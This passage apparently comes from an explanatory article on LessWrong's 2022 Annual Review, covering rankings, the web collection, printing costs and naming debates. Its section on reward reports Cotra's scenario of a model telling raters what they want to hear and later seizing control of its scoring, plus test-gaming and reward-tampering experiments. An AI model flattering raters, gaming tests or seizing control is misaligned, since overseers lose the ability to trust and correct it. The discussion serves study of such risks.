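Even so, the two camps have moved closer together, mostly in Grace's direction. In 2023, the public reaction to ChatGPT encouraged MIRI to make policy one of its three objectives. Yudkowsky now wants a global shutdown of AI research, as he says in his reply to Kosoy. Grace was right that slowing AI down deserved more attention. No one yet knows whether a slowdown would work, since the leading companies have kept releasing stronger models through 2026.

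### Whether AI will want reward

Reinforcement learning gives a system a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does and makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined a company training one model this way on many kinds of office and research work, with people rating the results. Because raters make mistakes, the model will sometimes score higher by telling them what they want to hear. Training therefore teaches it to do whatever scores well, which she called "playing the training game". In her scenario, the model behaves well while people can still correct it. Once copies of it run much of the economy and people can no longer correct it, taking control of the scoring may be the best way to secure a high score.

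In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against the assumption that such a system would care about its score. He compared it to a person eating pizza, whose brain responds to the taste with reward that strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts are about pizza, friends and shops, and rarely about reward. Similarly, rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that pressing a certain button delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press it, and doing so might even make it stop caring about rubbish.

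Turner argued that selecting systems for high reward in training need not produce systems that want reward, since evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without producing humans who want it. Yudkowsky had used the same example in "AGI Ruin" to support a more pessimistic conclusion. Some learning methods provably end up maximising reward, but the proofs assume that the system tries every option, and a robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

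If Turner is right, only part of Cotra's argument fails. She also considered a model that learned some other goal in training, and thought it too would seize control, to stop people from changing that goal. Turner's essay includes a remark by his collaborator Quintin Pope that an AI might want control of the reward button for this reason.

Turner also narrowed his claim in September 2023, adding a note that limits it to methods that use reward to adjust a network's behaviour directly, without the network planning ahead in a learned model of the world. Gwern held that a broad range of learning methods do produce systems that pursue reward, and in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a user asked for proofs or experiments to settle the dispute between the two.

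Turner has since conceded a weakness that is more serious for today's AI. He had pictured a system that starts out with no information about reward. A language model is trained on many texts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to be a model's main aim.

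Turner defends his argument by distinguishing pursuing the reward itself from finding an unintended way to do the task, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. Models often find such workarounds, but pursuing the reward itself seems to be rare. In an experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

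That experiment covered only tampering with the reward. A model could also choose its actions to get reward without tampering, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just be using "reward" to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI.

So Turner's strict claim may still be true. But Cotra's scenario starts with a model that has learned to do whatever scores well, and models that cheat on their tests have learned something similar. Nobody yet knows whether a more capable model would also seize control of the scoring.

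### What moved, and what stayed low

The reviews and the final vote changed the top of the list little. Nine of the final top ten had been among the first eleven after nominations. The exception, Cotra's post, had been outside the top 20. "Simulators" fell from 3rd to 15th and "Epistemic Legibility" from 8th to 16th. Further down, "The shard theory of human values" fell from 15th to 49th and "Limerence Messes Up Your Rationality Real Bad, Yo" from 16th to 46th.

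The hostile reviews may have hurt "Simulators", which fell 12 places after the nominations. But RobertM gave only the order of posts at that stage, not their scores, so the fall could reflect a small loss of support.

Some influential research ranked well down the list. The report on sparse autoencoders came 67th, and "Toy Models of Superposition", an Anthropic paper on superposition in very small networks, came 73rd. In the comments under *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, a researcher had called the Anthropic paper one of the best of the year and asked whether work first published elsewhere could compete. Such work was eligible, but many of the paper's readers had probably never opened the LessWrong copy.

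Technical work could still rank well. A study of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, came 31st. "Causal Scrubbing" came 34th, even though Shlegeris had explained in his review why so few people used it.

Under RobertM's post in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, a user wrote that there was little point in reviewing posts on other subjects if AI posts were going to win all the top places by default. AI had been the main topic since 2022 and had changed who read the forum. If the top seven were all about AI, the user said, LessWrong might as well call itself an AI site and treat the rest as "mere hobbyist content". The user suggested two lists of 25 instead.

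A team member replied that a single top 50 was still worth having and that the other posts were meaningful, but was willing to split the list if it was putting people off. But that member had no say in the year's final decisions, and the results came out as one list.

The top seven posts were all about AI. "Staring into the abyss as a core life skill", Kuhn's essay on making oneself face unpleasant possibilities, was the highest-ranked post on another subject, in 8th place. The balance was more even lower down. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the top 50 posts were not about AI, so separate lists of 25 AI posts and 25 others would have made room for only about five more posts on other subjects.

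## The "Best of LessWrong" collection

The organisers kept a single top 50 but displayed the posts by subject. "Best of LessWrong" has six parts, which the team calls books: Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. A team member, kave, announced the collection on 28 February 2024 in *New LessWrong review winner UI (“The LeastWrong” section and full-art post pages)*. It included the top 50 from each of the five Reviews held by then, or about 250 posts.

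Each post in the top 50 has a square in a grid of posts and a redesigned page with an illustration that fills the width of the screen. Apart from this and the rank, their authors apparently received nothing. The team tried to put the most accessible posts in the most prominent squares, so readers can't tell a post's rank from its position.

Each square stays dark for logged-in users until they have read the post. In the team's tests, people enjoyed filling in the picture, and read or at least looked at more posts to do it. But the software counted a post as read as soon as someone opened it, and one user complained that a ten-second glance was enough. A team member replied that they had long wanted to record how much of a post people read, but this would take a lot more engineering.

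### Why the team stopped printing books

The team had printed the results of the first three Reviews as sets of books. According to LessWrong's page about them, the five volumes for 2018 were on epistemology (how people come to know things), agency, coordination, curiosity and alignment, and the four for 2019 were on trust, modularity, incentives and failure. One of those nine volumes was specifically about AI, compared with two of the six books on the web. The larger share probably reflects the forum's turn towards AI, although themes like "failure" are broad enough to include posts on almost anything.

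The books also came out long after the votes they were based on.

| Posts from | Form | Results | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *A Map That Reflects the Territory* | January 2020 | December 2020 | 10 months |
| 2019 | *The Engines of Cognition* | February 2021 | December 2021 | almost 11 months |
| 2020 | *The Carving of Reality* | February 2022 | August 2023 | 18 months |
| 2021 | web collection | February 2023 | February 2024 | almost 13 months |
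| 2022 | web collection | February 2024 | February 2024 | under 4 weeks |

When Habryka opened the 2022 Review, he announced that there would be no book for 2021 or 2022. The team had sold many thousands of copies of the earlier books, and people had told him the books were among their favourite possessions. But each year's set took four to five months of staff time, and the books had lost money once that time was counted. Funding had also fallen. He was considering an ebook instead, and perhaps an audiobook.

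A commenter on *The LessWrong 2022 Review* didn't understand why printing took so long once an ebook existed. A team member had once thought the same, but then saw the team make three sets, each of which took hundreds of hours and sometimes over a thousand. The work included catching misspelt usernames and blurry text in resized diagrams, and reworking passages that made sense only with clickable links. Narrowing a margin by a quarter of an inch to save paper meant checking about a thousand pages again. The team had also tried hiring a bookmaker, which was expensive and didn't work out.

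Team members disagreed about what all this cost. One estimated $20,000 to $40,000 a year, based on a couple of months' salary plus odd jobs, but didn't count the value of other work the staff could have done. Another first thought the cost was ten times as much. Only two people were working full-time, without other commitments, on the team's top priority, a feature for written dialogues between users. Losing a colleague for a month or two might reduce the team's focus on it by as much as 30%. The first team member readily agreed that $200,000 was closer, but described it as more like the price at which the team would be happy to do the work, and thought they would still consider doing it for a $40,000 donation.

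The two figures measure different things, since only the higher one includes the value of the work the team would have to put off. The lower one looks a little low even as an estimate of wages alone. Over Habryka's four to five staff months, $20,000 is at most $5,000 a month, which is not much for skilled staff in Berkeley.

The team set prices so that a print run roughly broke even, covering some of the labour but not full salaries. Charging more might have helped, and one buyer would have paid $40 or even $50 a set every time. But if a set sold 4,000 copies, recovering $200,000 would add $50 to the price of each copy, on top of printing.

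In February, kave gave another reason for the change, saying that only a small fraction of the essays' readers ever saw the books. A web page reaches far more of those readers, and the team can add to it each year without another print run.

### Pictures and summaries

To illustrate the collection, the team gave each essay to GPT-4 and asked for three visual metaphors, with instructions not to suggest things like a person reading a book on rationality. Each metaphor went into a prompt for Midjourney, an image generator, along with a sample picture to keep the style consistent. The moderators then picked their favourite of about twelve images. For 250 posts, that would be about 3,000 images to look through.

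Most commenters found the result beautiful, but several found it hard to use. The pictures changed abruptly as the cursor moved, and white titles disappeared against pale pictures, so the team strengthened the shadows behind the text. One user objected to a cover picture of a futuristic city with flying vehicles because it resembled imagery from the movement to speed up AI. A team member replied that most people on LessWrong want flying cars too, and that AI is an outlier among technologies in its risks and benefits.

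A more serious complaint was that readers had only a title, an author and a picture to help them choose a post. One reader described clicking around until something looked appealing. Another proposed asking authors for summaries of about 50 words. A team member answered that writing one for every post would take too much effort, and that having them for only some posts would make a crowded page confusing. The team member added that showing the top review instead wouldn't help much, because reviews tended to be generic praise or to assume that the reader already knew the post.

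By December 2024, the team had added a table of contents below the pictures, with a short summary of each post, and the page displayed well-received reviews. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon acknowledged that choosing posts by their covers had felt wrong on a site meant to encourage deep engagement. The reviews could also appear on the front page when LessWrong featured the post there. Raemon advised reviewers to put their main point in the first sentence, since people skimming the page might see nothing else.

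### Betting on future winners

Results for 2022 posts came between 13 and 25 months after publication. To give authors an earlier signal, the team set up prediction markets on newer posts with more than 100 karma. Traders bet on whether a post will reach the top 50 of its year, and the market price is used to estimate the probability. If the estimate is above 50%, the post's karma appears in gold. LessWrong's page about the Annual Review describes the markets and the artwork as experiments in keeping people thinking about the Review all year.

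The team hoped that the Review judges lasting value better than karma does, so that accurate forecasts of its results would improve authors' incentives straight away. But even a perfectly accurate market only forecasts what the voters will like. If they overlook good technical work because few of them have read it, the market should also give that work a low chance of doing well. The gold number could also make a forecast partly self-fulfilling, since it may attract readers who can then vote for the post.

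### What a place in the collection certifies

The collection's first name was "The LeastWrong", a pun that divided commenters. Some already disliked the name LessWrong because outsiders can take it as a boast about being less wrong than everybody else, when it is supposed to be about making fewer mistakes than before. They thought the new name would make the boast explicit. One team member defended it as obviously half a joke, and thought that "Best of LessWrong" was an exaggeration too and that the most accurate name, "LessWrong Review Winners", was too long for most places on the site.

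Other critics objected that the name presented the winners as the site's most accurate posts. One pointed out that voters also reward originality, depth and importance, and often favor posts that would matter a lot if true. Another added that the community has too few people to check every claim. Users also vote for posts that mattered to them personally or that they often refer to, and the team's guidance on what a vote means had changed over the years.

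The 2022 results support these critics. Voters could reasonably value both "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply, but the two can't both be right where they contradict each other. The same is true of Turner's and Cotra's essays.

A team member soon changed the name to "Best Of LessWrong", "by popular demand", but reserved the right to change it back. The team member kept the old name in the page's web address as a joke for those who notice. LessWrong's introduction to the collection also still contains the phrase "choosing the least wrong of LessWrong".

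Accuracy came up again when the 2024 Review opened in December 2025. A user proposed an "anti-review" to identify popular posts that had turned out to be false, or so confused that they might as well have been. The user compared the existing Review to a common mistake in the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people often test a rule by looking for cases that fit it and neglect those that could disprove it. The user admitted that an anti-review would be even more socially awkward.

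One reply was that anyone can already make such a list by taking the high-karma posts and removing those that did well in the Review. A fad might never get a thorough review, but that does no harm if everyone knows it was a fad. People also occasionally nominate posts they consider bad so that someone will look back at them.

That method would produce a poor list. A popular post can do badly in the Review because it was wrong, but also because few voters had read it or nobody reviewed it. In 2022, 195 posts missed the ballot for lack of a review, which doesn't mean they were all mistaken. The method also misses the posts the user was most worried about, the wrong but still loved ones, because they score highly both initially and in the Review.

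Displaying reviews does more about those posts. The organisers pointed out that a critical review with 10 karma appears beside the post even if the post wins. They gave the example of a post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The post was a leading candidate in the 2023 Review, and people who skim past it now see John Wentworth's opposing view. Readers don't have to agree with a review for it to appear, because LessWrong users vote on agreement separately from karma. But the system does nothing about a mistaken post that nobody has criticised.

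### The collection since 2022

The 2023 Review also made it easier to bring in work from outside LessWrong. A user could now paste in the address of a paper or blog post instead of reposting it by hand, and the software would import a draft for them to tidy up. Raemon wanted the Review to cover the whole literature on AI risk, including research never posted on LessWrong. The person submitting a piece had to write a short review explaining why it mattered. They were listed as a co-author by default, though the team would sometimes try to connect the piece to its real author.

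The results of the 2024 Review came out on 7 February 2026.

| | 2022 Review | 2024 Review |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published that year | 5,330 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 579 | 671 |
| Ranked | 161 | 196 |
| Voters | 333 | 363 |

Users had fewer posts to choose from than in the 2022 Review, but they nominated and ranked more of them. Only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more votes, the minimum for earning an icon on the home page. The rest, more than 60%, cast five or fewer on a ballot with about 200 posts.

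Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. Of the 94 reviewers, RobertM especially valued Vanessa Kosoy, partly because she reviewed posts that others tended to skip. RobertM also praised Zack M. Davis, whose reviews drew the most disagreement from readers. At least one of Davis's reviews had influenced RobertM's vote. The team had not yet added the new winners to the collection when the results appeared.

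LessWrong had apparently not announced a Review of 2025's posts by 5 December 2026. This is a short delay at most, because the previous seven Reviews all opened between 21 November and 5 December. The team argues every year about whether the Review is worth the time, and so far it has always gone ahead.
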